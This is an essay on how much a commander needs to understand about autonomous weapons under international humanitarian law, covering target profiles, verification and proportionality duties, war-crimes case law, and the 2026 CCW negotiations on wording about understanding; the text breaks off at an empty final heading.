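# How much a commander needs to understand about an autonomous weapon

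## Weapons that select targets by sensor, and who has to understand them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Engaging a target means applying force to it, usually by exploding something on or near it. The definition includes simple, old weapons such as landmines, as well as drones that search for trucks with a camera and image-recognition software.

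People who use these weapons know what they want to hit and roughly where and for how long the weapon will be working. They don't know which object it will hit, or exactly when or where. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, traces most of the legal difficulty to this gap. Users have to judge whether a strike is acceptable before the weapon starts working, and their judgement can only be as good as their knowledge of what the weapon will do.

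### From sensor to strike

In August 2019, Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, published Richard Moyes's discussion paper *Target profiles*. The paper describes a single sequence common to all weapons that select targets by sensor. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and if the analysis meets certain conditions, the weapon applies force at a particular time and place. The sequence runs without human involvement within a limited area and period. People set those limits by choosing where the weapon goes, how far it can travel, and often when it switches itself off.

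An anti-personnel mine senses, analyses and applies force without electronics. The pressure plate is the sensor, a spring that gives way under more than about 10 kilograms does the analysis, and the detonation is the force. In a missile-defence system, a radar supplies the data, a computer checks whether each echo has the speed and direction of an incoming missile, and the system fires a gun or interceptor at whatever matches.

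The conditions in the middle step, which the sensors must detect for the weapon to apply force, are called the target profile. The mine's profile is "heavier than 10 kilograms" and includes nothing else about a soldier. A profile stands in for the intended targets, which are the things the commander means to attack, but it always fits some other things too. An object that fits the profile but isn't an intended target is a false match.

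### A place and a time, or a kind of thing

Most weapons in history have worked differently. Guns, artillery shells and aircraft bombs apply force to a "where and when", a contrast that Moyes credits to remarks by the researcher Heather Roff in 2016. A person works out that the target will be at a certain place and time and sends the force there. The weapon needs no description of the target, which can be anything that has a location. The intelligence may be bad, the shell may fall short, or a computer may have done the aiming, but a person still chose the place and time.

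The user of an autonomous weapon relies on a description of a kind of target, and the weapon's sensors determine where and when it applies force. According to Article 36, these weapons appeal to militaries because they let a force attack objects whose position it doesn't know or that haven't arrived yet, react faster than a person could, and sometimes use a smaller charge, since the weapon finds the vehicle instead of saturating the area around it.

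Several such weapons have been in service for a long time.

| Weapon | What the sensor measures | Typical target profile |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Pressure | More than about 10 kg |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Pressure | More than about 150 kg |
| Sensor-fuzed anti-armour munition (SMArt 155, BONUS) | Heat and shape | The heat-shape of an armoured vehicle |
| Acoustic torpedo | Sound in water | The sound signature of a ship |
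| Missile defence | Radar echoes | An object with the signature, speed and direction of an incoming missile |

The weights are illustrative and vary between mine models. Loitering munitions also belong in this category, at least those that circle an area until they detect a particular radar signal and then dive on its source.

Except with mines, militaries have tightly limited their use of these weapons. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can call off an attack. In those conditions a user can manage with fairly limited knowledge of the target profile, because very little else nearby would match it. The ICRC also sees militaries expanding the types of target and the places of use, and as they do, that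 limited knowledge stops being enough.

Weapons that only steer themselves fall outside the definition. If a person picks out a particular tank on a screen and the missile then follows it, the person has chosen the target. Article 36 puts such weapons in a separate category, and the ICRC also excludes weapons that only lock on to a target someone has already designated. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a Ukrainian drone whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres of flight. Its maker, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that this kind of software can navigate, choose a target, or fly toward one. Only choosing the target would make the drone an autonomous weapon, but this can be hard to see from outside, because a video of the final dive would look much the same whether a person or the software had chosen the target.

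States also disagree about where the category begins. France has maintained that fully autonomous weapons don't exist yet, while Switzerland has said that a weapon could be quite unintelligent in design and still be highly autonomous in the functions that matter. The Swiss view seems more useful for working out what users must understand, because someone who lays a mine and someone who launches a searching drone both have to foresee what will set off a weapon they no longer direct. The problem is easier to see in the mine, which has no software to complicate it.

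### A profile that nobody wrote down

The newer weapons differ in how their makers arrive at the target profile. An engineer chose the mine's 10 kilograms and could print the figure on the casing. With machine learning, developers show a program many example images, and the program adjusts itself until it sorts them correctly. It can become good at recognising tanks even though no one has written out the criteria it uses.

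Both sides in Ukraine now report weapons of this kind. *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026) relays the ministry's claim that a neural network lets Ukrainian mid-range drones identify and engage targets and tell decoys from real equipment. The best-documented Russian case is a Molniya-type drone that exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators sent the drone to that gas station, and software reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks picked the final target. The drone had no antennas for remote control, so it seems nobody could have called it back.

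Investigators know an unusual amount about this drone because its computer was not encrypted. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, they could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the classes of object to attack. The account is based on a *New York Times* investigation that relied on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team, so it reflects only one side of the war, although that side held the wreckage.

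In *Lethal algorithms*, the weapons-technology specialist Amy McAuliffe calls this only partial autonomy because people chose the general area. She has a point about degree, since one gas station is a much smaller area than a whole district. But people choose the area for every autonomous weapon, including a minefield, and if the Ukrainian account is right, no one chose the tank. The Molniya counts as autonomous under the definition used for mines and missile defence.

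The case also suggests that users need to understand more than a weapon's target profile. The three people died because the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit the wall, and went off near where they were sheltering below, not because the software mistook them for a propane tank. A user who knew exactly what the recogniser reacted to would still have needed to know how the aircraft flies among tall buildings. Nor does understanding a weapon make its use lawful. Local officials cited by the San Juan Daily Star say that Russia has been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks. If so, the users may have understood the target profile perfectly well.

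### Commanders, operators and the law

The commander is the person who decides on an attack and is accountable for it. The operator is the person who sets up, activates or supervises the weapon. On a warship these might be the captain and a sailor at a console, and in a small drone unit they might be the same person. "User" covers both where the difference doesn't matter.

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, places its duties on these people. The ICRC stresses that some of the duties fall expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that a human always makes the decision to launch, however much the machine does afterwards. Three rules matter most:

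- Distinction obliges the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions in attack are the steps that planners and commanders must take, so far as feasible, to verify that the targets are lawful ones and to limit harm to civilians.

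These three rules already apply to autonomous weapons, regardless of the outcome of the Geneva talks on a dedicated instrument. In November 2026, states extended those talks by two years, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. A commander can't apply any of the three rules without some forecast of what the weapon will strike.

### The gunner and the steel

That forecast could rest on functional or technical understanding. Functional understanding means knowing what the weapon will react to, what it will do and where it fails. Technical understanding means knowing how the sensors, software and models produce that behaviour. Someone with a functional understanding of a mine knows that it explodes under anything heavier than 10 kilograms, while someone with a technical understanding also knows how the spring and fuze make this happen.

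The usual argument that functional understanding is enough starts from ordinary weapons. A howitzer gunner knows how far a shell will carry, how widely the rounds scatter around the aim point, and how far from the burst the blast and fragments will kill. She probably knows nothing about the metallurgy of the casing, and no one thinks she should. The steel affects her decision only through range, spread and blast. Other people have studied the steel, fired the shell many times and put the results into tables, so knowing metallurgy wouldn't change where she fires.

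In the podcast episode *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), the host, Uldduz Sohrabi, makes the same point by noting that people talk to each other through computers without knowing how the computers work. Moyes largely agrees. He thinks the user doesn't need to understand the weapon's code, though he would like somebody to. But he thinks the user does need to know what will trigger force, including whether civilian vehicles would trigger an anti-vehicle weapon. In the 2019 paper for Article 36, he says the commander can do without knowing the sensor values only if the people who tested the weapon found out what sets it off and passed that on.

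The gunner comparison begins to fail when her crew loads a SMArt 155, an artillery shell that releases submunitions to scan the ground for armoured vehicles. An ordinary shell bursts where it lands, whether a tank or a school bus is there, so its firing tables hold for any aim point once the crew has corrected for wind, temperature and a few other things it can measure. The gunner learns separately what is at the aim point. With the SMArt 155, the objects on the ground help determine where the force goes. An equivalent firing table would need an entry for every sort of object the submunitions might pass over, in every condition that changes how the object appears to the sensor, which is more than any test range can supply.

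A stray shell usually lands fairly close to the aim point, but a munition that selects its target by sensor can mistake an object anywhere in its search area for a target, and may hit it squarely.

The user of an autonomous weapon has to reason about cases that nobody tested, and this is the best argument for requiring technical understanding. A commander who knows that a munition detects engine heat can guess how it will respond to a delivery lorry that has just pulled up, even if the trials included no lorries. But it isn't obvious whether this counts as knowing how the weapon works or only how it behaves. "It reacts to hot engines" describes behaviour, and a good manual could include that sentence, but someone had to know about the sensor to write it. Some of the disagreement over how much users must know is probably about where to draw this line. The rest is about weapons whose behaviour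 nobody can describe in such a sentence.

### Enough for which decision

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. What counts as sufficient depends on what the understanding is for. An operator watching a missile-defence console has seconds to decide whether to stop an engagement, so he must recognise quickly that something is going wrong. A commander has to decide beforehand whether to use the weapon, and needs some idea of every strike that could follow.

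How much a commander needs to understand about the same weapon also depends on where it is used. In a legal commentary quoted by Article 36, Gro Nystuen and Stuart Casey-Maslen (2010) write that an attack with the SMArt 155 or BONUS is more likely to be lawful in a desert full of military vehicles than in a populated area where civilian vehicles are mixed in. The commander doesn't need to know how the munition responds to a bus when using it in the desert, but that may be the most important thing to know about it in a populated area.

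A commander must decide whether to activate a particular autonomous weapon against particular intended targets, in a particular place and for a particular time. The question is therefore whether functional understanding is enough to make that decision lawfully and competently, or whether the decision sometimes requires technical understanding too.

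## What the law requires a commander to know

International humanitarian law requires commanders to understand a weapon only by implication, because they cannot carry out certain other duties without knowing something about what the weapon will do. Most of these duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye never joined the treaty, but several of its duties also bind states as customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as binding. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari counts the duty to verify targets among these customary duties.

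### The knowledge behind each duty

Before sending a loitering munition to search ten kilometres of road for armoured vehicles, a commander must, under Article 57 of the protocol, take every feasible step to verify that what he attacks is a military objective and has no special protection. Unlike a gunner aiming at a building, he has no particular object to check, so he has to find out what sort of thing would set the munition off and what else on that road would do the same. An armoured ambulance, for example, has special protection, but it may share a chassis with a troop carrier and look much the same on a heat sensor, and the red cross on its side helps only if the weapon can detect it.

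The same article obliges him to take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. He could use a missile that a person steers, or give the autonomous munition a shorter search time or a smaller search area. To choose sensibly, he needs some idea of how each option would change the risk. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, he must also pick the one likely to endanger civilians least, and the munition won't select targets on that basis unless someone designed it to.

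The commander must also judge proportionality, which requires forecasting civilian harm from knowledge of both the weapon and the place. In an invented example, a munition in trials reacted to 90 per cent of the armoured vehicles it passed over and 1 per cent of the lorries. Over a desert camp with 20 armoured vehicles and 10 lorries, about 18 armoured vehicles and 0.1 lorries would set it off, so it would almost certainly hit something military. Over a road with 2 armoured vehicles and 600 lorries, about 1.8 armoured vehicles and 6 lorries would set it off, so it would be more likely to hit a lorry. A commander who knows only the trial results therefore can't judge proportionality.

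Article 57 also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The commander therefore needs to know whether anyone can call the munition back, how late they can do it, and what the operator will be able to see by then. Nobody can call back a weapon like the Molniya drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, which had no antennas for remote control, so the commander has to settle before launch everything that he might otherwise have corrected later.

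Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that can't be directed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects can't be limited as the protocol requires. Limits on effects include limits in time, so someone who lays mines needs to know whether and when they will switch themselves off. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) connects this article with the draft rules under discussion in Geneva, in talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In the ICRC's view, a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, together with requirements of predictability and reliability, would put the prohibition into practice.

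These duties require the commander to know how the weapon will behave in the circumstances where he uses it, but not how its sensors and software produce that behaviour. Legally, it also doesn't seem to matter whether he learns this from firing tables, from an engineer, or from his own understanding of infrared sensors. But if the only way to foresee what a weapon will do on a particular road is to reason from its design, somebody has to do that reasoning before he can lawfully launch it there.

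### Information that was available

Courts judge a commander by what he knew at the time, not by what turned out to be true. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he thought Soviet troops were close behind him. He was wrong, but in 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over Finnmark because, as things looked to him, he could honestly have believed the destruction necessary.

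Later tribunals have also asked whether the belief was reasonable. In 2003 a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the chamber considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it similarly declared that commanders have to base their decisions on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them. It also took "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

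These cases and declarations are mostly about information on the enemy, which is hard to get because the enemy hides it. Information about an army's own weapon is easier to get, because the army owns the munition, can test it, and can question the manufacturer. "Available" information should therefore include the manual, any conditions that the legal review attached to the weapon's use, and reports from other units that have fired it. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor thought that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about potential targets. That duty could easily be extended to information about the weapon that will select the targets.

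The commander doesn't have to repeat the trials himself. He can rely on the people who ran them, as he relies on a map, unless he has reason to doubt them. A lieutenant who received new drone software three days ago has less information reasonably available to him than a ministry that has owned a missile for ten years.

Sometimes nobody has the information a commander needs, for example if the munition has never been flown over civilian lorries. The reasonable-commander standard doesn't then allow him to assume that it won't target them, because he knows, or could easily find out, that this hasn't been tested. He must still choose his means with care, which may require a different weapon or a road without civilian lorries.

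### What remains to verify after launch

Sari argues that a commander using an autonomous weapon can't finish verifying the target before launch. He divides the duty to verify into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, deciding what the target is in law, and confirming that the thing about to be struck is that target. He calls the last task individuation. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), his summary for the Lieber Institute's blog at the US military academy at West Point, illustrates it with mobile rocket launchers. A lawyer can decide in advance that such launchers are military objectives, but that doesn't settle whether the thing a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

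People can complete all four tasks before firing when a person picks the target. When the weapon picks it, they can still decide which category is lawful to attack, build the target profile, and set how close a match has to be, but individuation has to happen after launch because until then there is no individual object to confirm. One of Sari's examples is the Harpy, an Israeli radar-seeking loitering munition. It compares the emissions it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and breaks off its dive if the radar stops emitting. People decided that hostile radars are military objectives and assembled the library, but the munition confirms the particular emitter. The SPICE-250, another Israeli weapon, carries out more of the targeting process itself, since it recognises targets by learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones.

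Sari concludes that the duty of verification continues after activation and that the machine has to carry out part of it. He thinks the same about proportionality, because nobody can weigh the harm around a target without knowing which target it is. The ICRC takes nearly the opposite view. It treats each strike as an attack that began when a person activated the weapon, and it wants users to be satisfied at that moment that every possible strike, across the whole area and period of operation, will be lawful. Sari replies that assessment at activation can't be enough, since the ICRC itself wants attackers to keep collecting and checking information during an attack, and after launch only the machine can do so. He adds that if people had to complete every legal assessment before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. A few commentators accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

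Sari's point about individuation seems right, but it is less clear that the machine is therefore performing a legal duty. The spring in a landmine also gathers information and compares it with a threshold, yet it would be strange to say that it verifies a target. Sari partly answers this by arguing that people may hand over a verification task only if the operator can anticipate how the system will perform it and account for the result afterwards. A mine would fail that test in most places, but the argument then depends on the operator's ability to anticipate. The ICRC could also point out that Article 57 requires only what is feasible. If the attacker can't verify a target after launch, the feasible precaution may have been to use a different weapon.

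The two views differ less for the commander than they first appear to. On the ICRC's view, he needs to know what will be in the area throughout the operation and which of those things the weapon would strike. On Sari's view, he needs to know how well the weapon tells objects apart in that area, which he can hardly judge without knowing what will be there.

Sari's account does add one item, which is that a commander must know what the weapon does when it meets a case beyond its abilities. He describes three possible designs. The system can hand the decision back to a person, which is slow. It can make the legal assessment itself, though it is widely agreed that current systems can't judge proportionality. Or it can break off the attack whenever such an assessment would be necessary. That would make the weapon much less useful militarily, because it would have to break off even where only civilian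 property was at risk. A commander has to know which design he has. For example, a weapon that only compares radar signals can't detect a school beside the radar, so the commander has to make sure himself that there isn't one.

### A class of targets and a "specific" objective

A more basic objection to sending a weapon after a class of targets is that Article 51(4) requires an attacker to direct the attack at a specific military objective. "Any tank on this road" only describes a class, so on a strict reading, a commander who launches a weapon on that basis has made an indiscriminate attack, even if the weapon destroys a tank.

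States discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW in the Group of Governmental Experts. In Geneva on 4 September 2026, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how the group understood the word "specific" in its definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation the attackers have identified, from a category or class within which the system determines what to engage. A weapon that determines what to engage within a class counts as autonomous.

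If "specific" meant the same in Article 51(4), every attack by a weapon that counts as autonomous because it chooses targets within a class would be indiscriminate. The states in the group can't have meant that, since their text prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. The chair was describing a category of weapons, not interpreting the protocol, so his remarks don't settle the legal question. They do show that the strict reading would prohibit much more than those states intended, including missile defences that have been in service for decades.

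A workable reading of the requirement to direct attacks at specific objectives is that a commander meets it if he has good grounds to believe that whatever fits the target profile, in that place and during that time, will be something he means to attack. A tank battalion that entered a closed valley this morning would satisfy this, and "any tank in the province this month" probably wouldn't. No international court has tested this reading against an autonomous weapon. If it is correct, the lawfulness of the attack depends on what the commander knows about both the profile and the place. A reading on which the attack becomes specific when the munition homes in on one vehicle is too generous, because a mine also explodes under one particular vehicle.

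The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, which would reduce how much a commander has to know. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, and can stop being so at any time. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying civilians before the strike. The commander would have less need to worry that a correctly recognised target was no longer a military objective, but just as much need to worry about false matches, such as the munition mistaking a lorry for a tank. Earlier versions of the draft that the ICRC was commenting on contained the restriction, but it had already been removed.

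### Orkan rockets on Zagreb

Judges have already decided what a leader's knowledge of a weapon's behaviour proves about an attack, though in a case involving unguided rockets rather than autonomous weapons. On 2 and 3 May 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring more than 200. Milan Martić, the president of the breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, had ordered the attacks. In June 2007 a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted him of crimes including attacks on civilians.

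The chamber found that each Orkan rocket carried 288 bomblets, which it released at a height of 800 to 1,000 metres and scattered over about two hectares. The Serb forces fired from roughly 50 kilometres away, the limit of the weapon's range, where a rocket could miss by about a kilometre in any direction. A circle of that radius covers more than 300 hectares, so a crew aiming at a ministry could not know which two hectares of central Zagreb the bomblets would land on. The chamber concluded that the Orkan could not hit specific targets at that range, and that it was therefore irrelevant whether Zagreb contained any military targets.

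The chamber found that those involved knew by 2 May what firing the Orkan at Zagreb would do. Extensive media coverage of the first attack removed any doubt before the second day's attack. The chamber treated the choice of such a weapon for such a place as evidence that Martić had deliberately made civilians the object of attack. In 2008 the Appeals Chamber upheld the convictions for the shelling.

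Only functional knowledge mattered. Martić had to know how widely the rocket's bomblets would spread, but nobody had to show that he understood its propellant or the mechanism that released them. The second day's attack also suggests how courts might treat autonomous weapons. A commander may plausibly say he did not foresee the first time a munition attacked buses, but he will struggle to say so about the second time if pictures of the first have been on television.

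But Martić is a fairly easy case, because he had presented the shelling as retaliation for a Croatian offensive and the rocket's spread was fixed and measurable. The tribunal had more trouble with Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whose artillery shelled several towns later that year. A trial chamber treated shells that fell more than 200 metres from a legitimate target as signs of an unlawful attack. In 2012 the Appeals Chamber rejected the 200-metre standard because the trial judges had not connected it to any evidence about how accurate the guns were in those conditions. It acquitted him by a majority. Prosecutors would find such evidence much harder to produce for a weapon whose errors depend on which vehicles are passing.

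### When ignorance is an excuse

If the commander's loitering munition hits a bus full of civilians, whether he has committed a crime depends largely on what he believed about the munition.

If competent people had tested the weapon around buses, its manual said that it ignores buses, and the commander had no reason to doubt this, he made a mistake of fact. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime. His mistake does, because he neither meant to hit civilians nor knew that he would.

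Suppose a commander knew that nobody had tested an autonomous weapon around buses, thought it might well attack one, and launched it anyway. He would have been reckless, meaning that he consciously took an unjustified risk. That could have been enough for a conviction at the Yugoslavia tribunal, where the Galić trial chamber held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly but excludes mere negligence.

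The ICC sets a higher standard under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which provides that, unless another rule applies, a person is guilty only if he acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, he must have meant to cause it or have been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges decided in 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, that this wording excludes recklessness. The court's Appeals Chamber described the standard as virtual certainty in its 2014 judgment on the militia leader Thomas Lubanga. A commander who saw a one-in-ten chance of hitting the bus would probably not have the knowledge Article 30 requires.

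If a commander launches 50 autonomous munitions, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, the chance that at least one will hit a civilian vehicle is over 99 per cent. He is then virtually certain that civilians will come under fire, though he can't say which munition will be responsible. International courts haven't settled whether they would consider the launches together in this way. Even if they did, the prosecutor would have to prove the rest of the crime, for instance that the commander knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

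The most troubling case is a commander who never asked about the munition or opened its manual, and to whom it didn't occur that it might attack a bus. That looks like negligence, which in principle is not enough for either court. (The Galić chamber also wrote that an attacker must have known or "should have been aware" that his victims were civilians, which is hard to reconcile with its exclusion of negligence.) The rules on command responsibility don't help much either. Under them, a commander can be liable for his subordinates' crimes if he should have known about them, but a munition isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime.

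International criminal law can therefore treat a commander who looked into the risk more harshly than one who didn't. This is uncomfortable, but it matters less than it might seem. Judges can infer from the circumstances that a commander who claims ignorance did know, much as they did with Martić. Military discipline and national criminal law can punish negligence, and a state can break the law even if no one in it had a guilty mind.

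For example, in June 1998, during the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs around a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele, killing dozens of people. The claims commission that the two countries set up after the war was not convinced that Eritrea had aimed at the school. It noted that the pilots and programmers were very inexperienced, and thought they might have loaded the wrong targeting data into the aircraft's computers. Their inexperience may help to explain why no one was a criminal, but in 2004 the commission still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions.

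### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

Diplomats in Geneva have tried to make some of this explicit. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of 18 December from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, prohibited outright the use of such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also called on states to ensure that the weapons' capabilities and limitations in their expected use, and their anticipated effects in different circumstances, "are understood". They were to do this through testing, including realistic simulations, and through guidance, training and instructions for operators and those in the chain of command.

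The passage on understanding was weaker than the prohibition, since it set out what states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". It also didn't specify who had to understand the weapon, so a state could have claimed to comply if its test engineers did but the commander didn't. A separate passage partly addressed this by calling for training so that personnel understand the capabilities and limitations of the weapon's autonomous functions in the circumstances they expect.

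Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted firmer language. Its statement on *Box IV* (2026), the part of the draft that dealt with understanding, asked for the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" to be deleted and for the text to be negotiated into a binding instrument. On 2 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the coalition's representative argued that users need an "adequate functional understanding" of a weapon, and must sufficiently limit its operation and effects, to exercise meaningful human control over it. On this view, a person who doesn't know what the weapon will do has no real control over the result and is hard to hold responsible for it. Even the coalition, one of the strongest critics of these weapons, asked for users to have a functional understanding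 rather than a technical one.

Pakistan's representative explained the reasoning at the same meeting. The draft required people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether its use would be lawful. He argued that they can do so only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable, and that their judgement is useful only if the weapon then consistently behaves as predicted. The argument doesn't depend on the draft, because Article 57 requires the same sort of forecast.

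The next day, the chair circulated a revised draft under which states would instead have to ensure that the weapon "can be understood". The chair explained, according to another automatic United Nations transcript, that "an understanding is difficult to ensure".

He has a point, since no government can guarantee what a commander understands. But a state fails the "are understood" requirement if its people don't understand the weapon, whereas it could meet the "can be understood" requirement with a good manual that nobody has read. That is because the

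newer wording covers only the weapon and the information that comes with it. The older wording could have been read as a duty to take reasonable steps, which is how Article 57 deals with targets that nobody can verify with certainty. The change doesn't relax the commander's existing duties, however. A commander who could have understood the weapon but didn't try to has hardly done everything feasible.

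The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that all 128 states parties to the CCW reached consensus on the night of 4 September. The chair presented the result the following week at a meeting to prepare the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "in different circumstances can be understood". He didn't mention capabilities and limitations, though he may have been abbreviating. The quotation comes from a transcript produced by speech-recognition software, which the UN doesn't treat as an official record. The authoritative wording is in the final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

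Some states joined the consensus but limited what it commits them to. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye said that the text creates no new legal obligations and that its references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as reflecting only the obligations each state already has, and it noted that it isn't a party to Additional Protocol I. It also said that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. A state that buys a weapon abroad therefore can't rely on this text to obtain either, and may have to learn how the weapon works from tests and documents.

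Russia objected on 2 September that predictability, traceability and explainability were unclear concepts, and that even agreeing to mention them would be a problem without definitions. It welcomed the consensus report the following week, but according to the United Nations transcript it still saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted to let each state decide the forms of human control. Its demand for definitions is reasonable up to a point, since a commander can't apply a predictability requirement without knowing how predictable the weapon has to be.

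In November 2026, the experts were given two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. A News reported that the review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the ICRC regretted. The experts had put forward their September text on the basis that it would not limit later discussions, so the words "are understood" could still return.

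## Knowing what the weapon will treat as a target

Whichever wording the diplomats settle on, a commander first has to understand what will trigger an autonomous weapon. Its designers have to translate a type of object that an army wants to destroy, such as a tank, into a condition that a sensor can check. In the podcast by Minor and colleagues, Moyes explains that they might consider what their sensors could detect about a tank, notice that its engine gives off heat, and base the target profile on that heat.

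### From a tank to a patch of heat

A vehicle is a tank because of its armour, its gun and the purpose it was built for. A heat sensor detects none of these, so the weapon's target profile has to use heat as a proxy. The ICRC (2022) calls such a profile "generalized", and a lorry with a hot engine may fit it as well as a tank does.

How closely a profile can follow the intention depends largely on the sensor. Designers who have only a pressure plate must describe every target by pressure. Designers of missile defences can be more specific, because few things besides missiles have the right combination of radar echo, speed and direction. Even so, Elizabeth Minor points out in the podcast that missile defences have struck civilian aircraft that fitted their profiles. According to Article 36, a weapon programmed with the sounds of individual enemy ships might have hardly any false matches.

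Profiles of heat and shape are harder for outsiders to judge. Nystuen and Casey-Maslen wrote in a 2010 commentary, quoted by Article 36, that it was not known what analysis anyone had done to compare the profiles in the SMArt 155 and BONUS with those of objects in common civilian use.

Designers must also decide how closely an object has to match the target profile. A tank standing at an odd angle or in the shade of a tree may not fit a narrow profile. Moyes notes that the munition would then fall to the ground and destroy itself, wasting hundreds of thousands of dollars, so developers and buyers have a reason to accept a looser match, even though it increases the number of false matches. Given this incentive, a commander can't assume that the maker drew the profile as narrowly as the technology allows.

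### Mines that people can set off

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It does not specify how the mine detects that person. If a mine explodes under any weight above 10 kilograms, enemy soldiers fit its target profile, but so do farmers, most children, sheep and every vehicle. Other models are more sensitive. *What is a landmine?*, by the mine-clearance organisation FSD, says that around 5 kilograms usually sets off a pressure mine, and that a pull of 2 kilograms on a tripwire can be enough to set off a mine.

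A person on foot can exceed the threshold of an antivehicle mine even when it is raised to 150 kilograms. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) describes research that the British campaign group Landmine Action did with Loughborough University and presented in 2001. The researchers found that a person who runs, skips or gets down from a truck can press on the ground with far more than the equivalent of 150 kilograms.

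A pressure plate responds to force, and a person who is landing presses harder than one who is standing still. The average force of a landing, as a multiple of body weight, is roughly 1 plus the ratio of the height of the drop to the distance over which the body comes to rest. If a 30-kilogram child jumps down 30 centimetres and comes to rest over 5 centimetres, she presses with an average of seven times her weight, the equivalent of 210 kilograms.

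Some mines also lack a single firing threshold. Human Rights Watch lists the Argentine FMK-3 as firing at 150 to 250 kilograms, so a load of 200 kilograms would presumably set off some of these mines and not others. Mine-clearance teams have also found anti-vehicle mines with the pressure plate removed, which makes them far more sensitive than any manual would suggest.

Pressure is only one way of detecting a vehicle. Some anti-vehicle mines have a tilt rod, an upright stick that a vehicle or a person can push over. Others fire when something breaks a thin wire, which a person can easily do. Magnetic fuzes react to metal objects or to a change in the magnetic field around them. A commander who knows only that his mines are anti-vehicle mines doesn't know what else will set them off.

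Sometimes the states that own the mines haven't been sure what sets them off either. Human Rights Watch reported in 2002 that Italy had classed the MIFF, a magnetic mine, as an anti-personnel mine and planned to destroy its stock, while Germany had apparently decided it was not one. They may have disagreed more about the treaty than the fuze, and the ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2005) shows that the legal question was still open three years later. But in France the uncertainty was plainly about the fuze. A national commission thought that three types of French magnetic mine should not, in theory, explode because a person came near, and recommended testing them to make sure.

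### What "it targets armoured vehicles" leaves out

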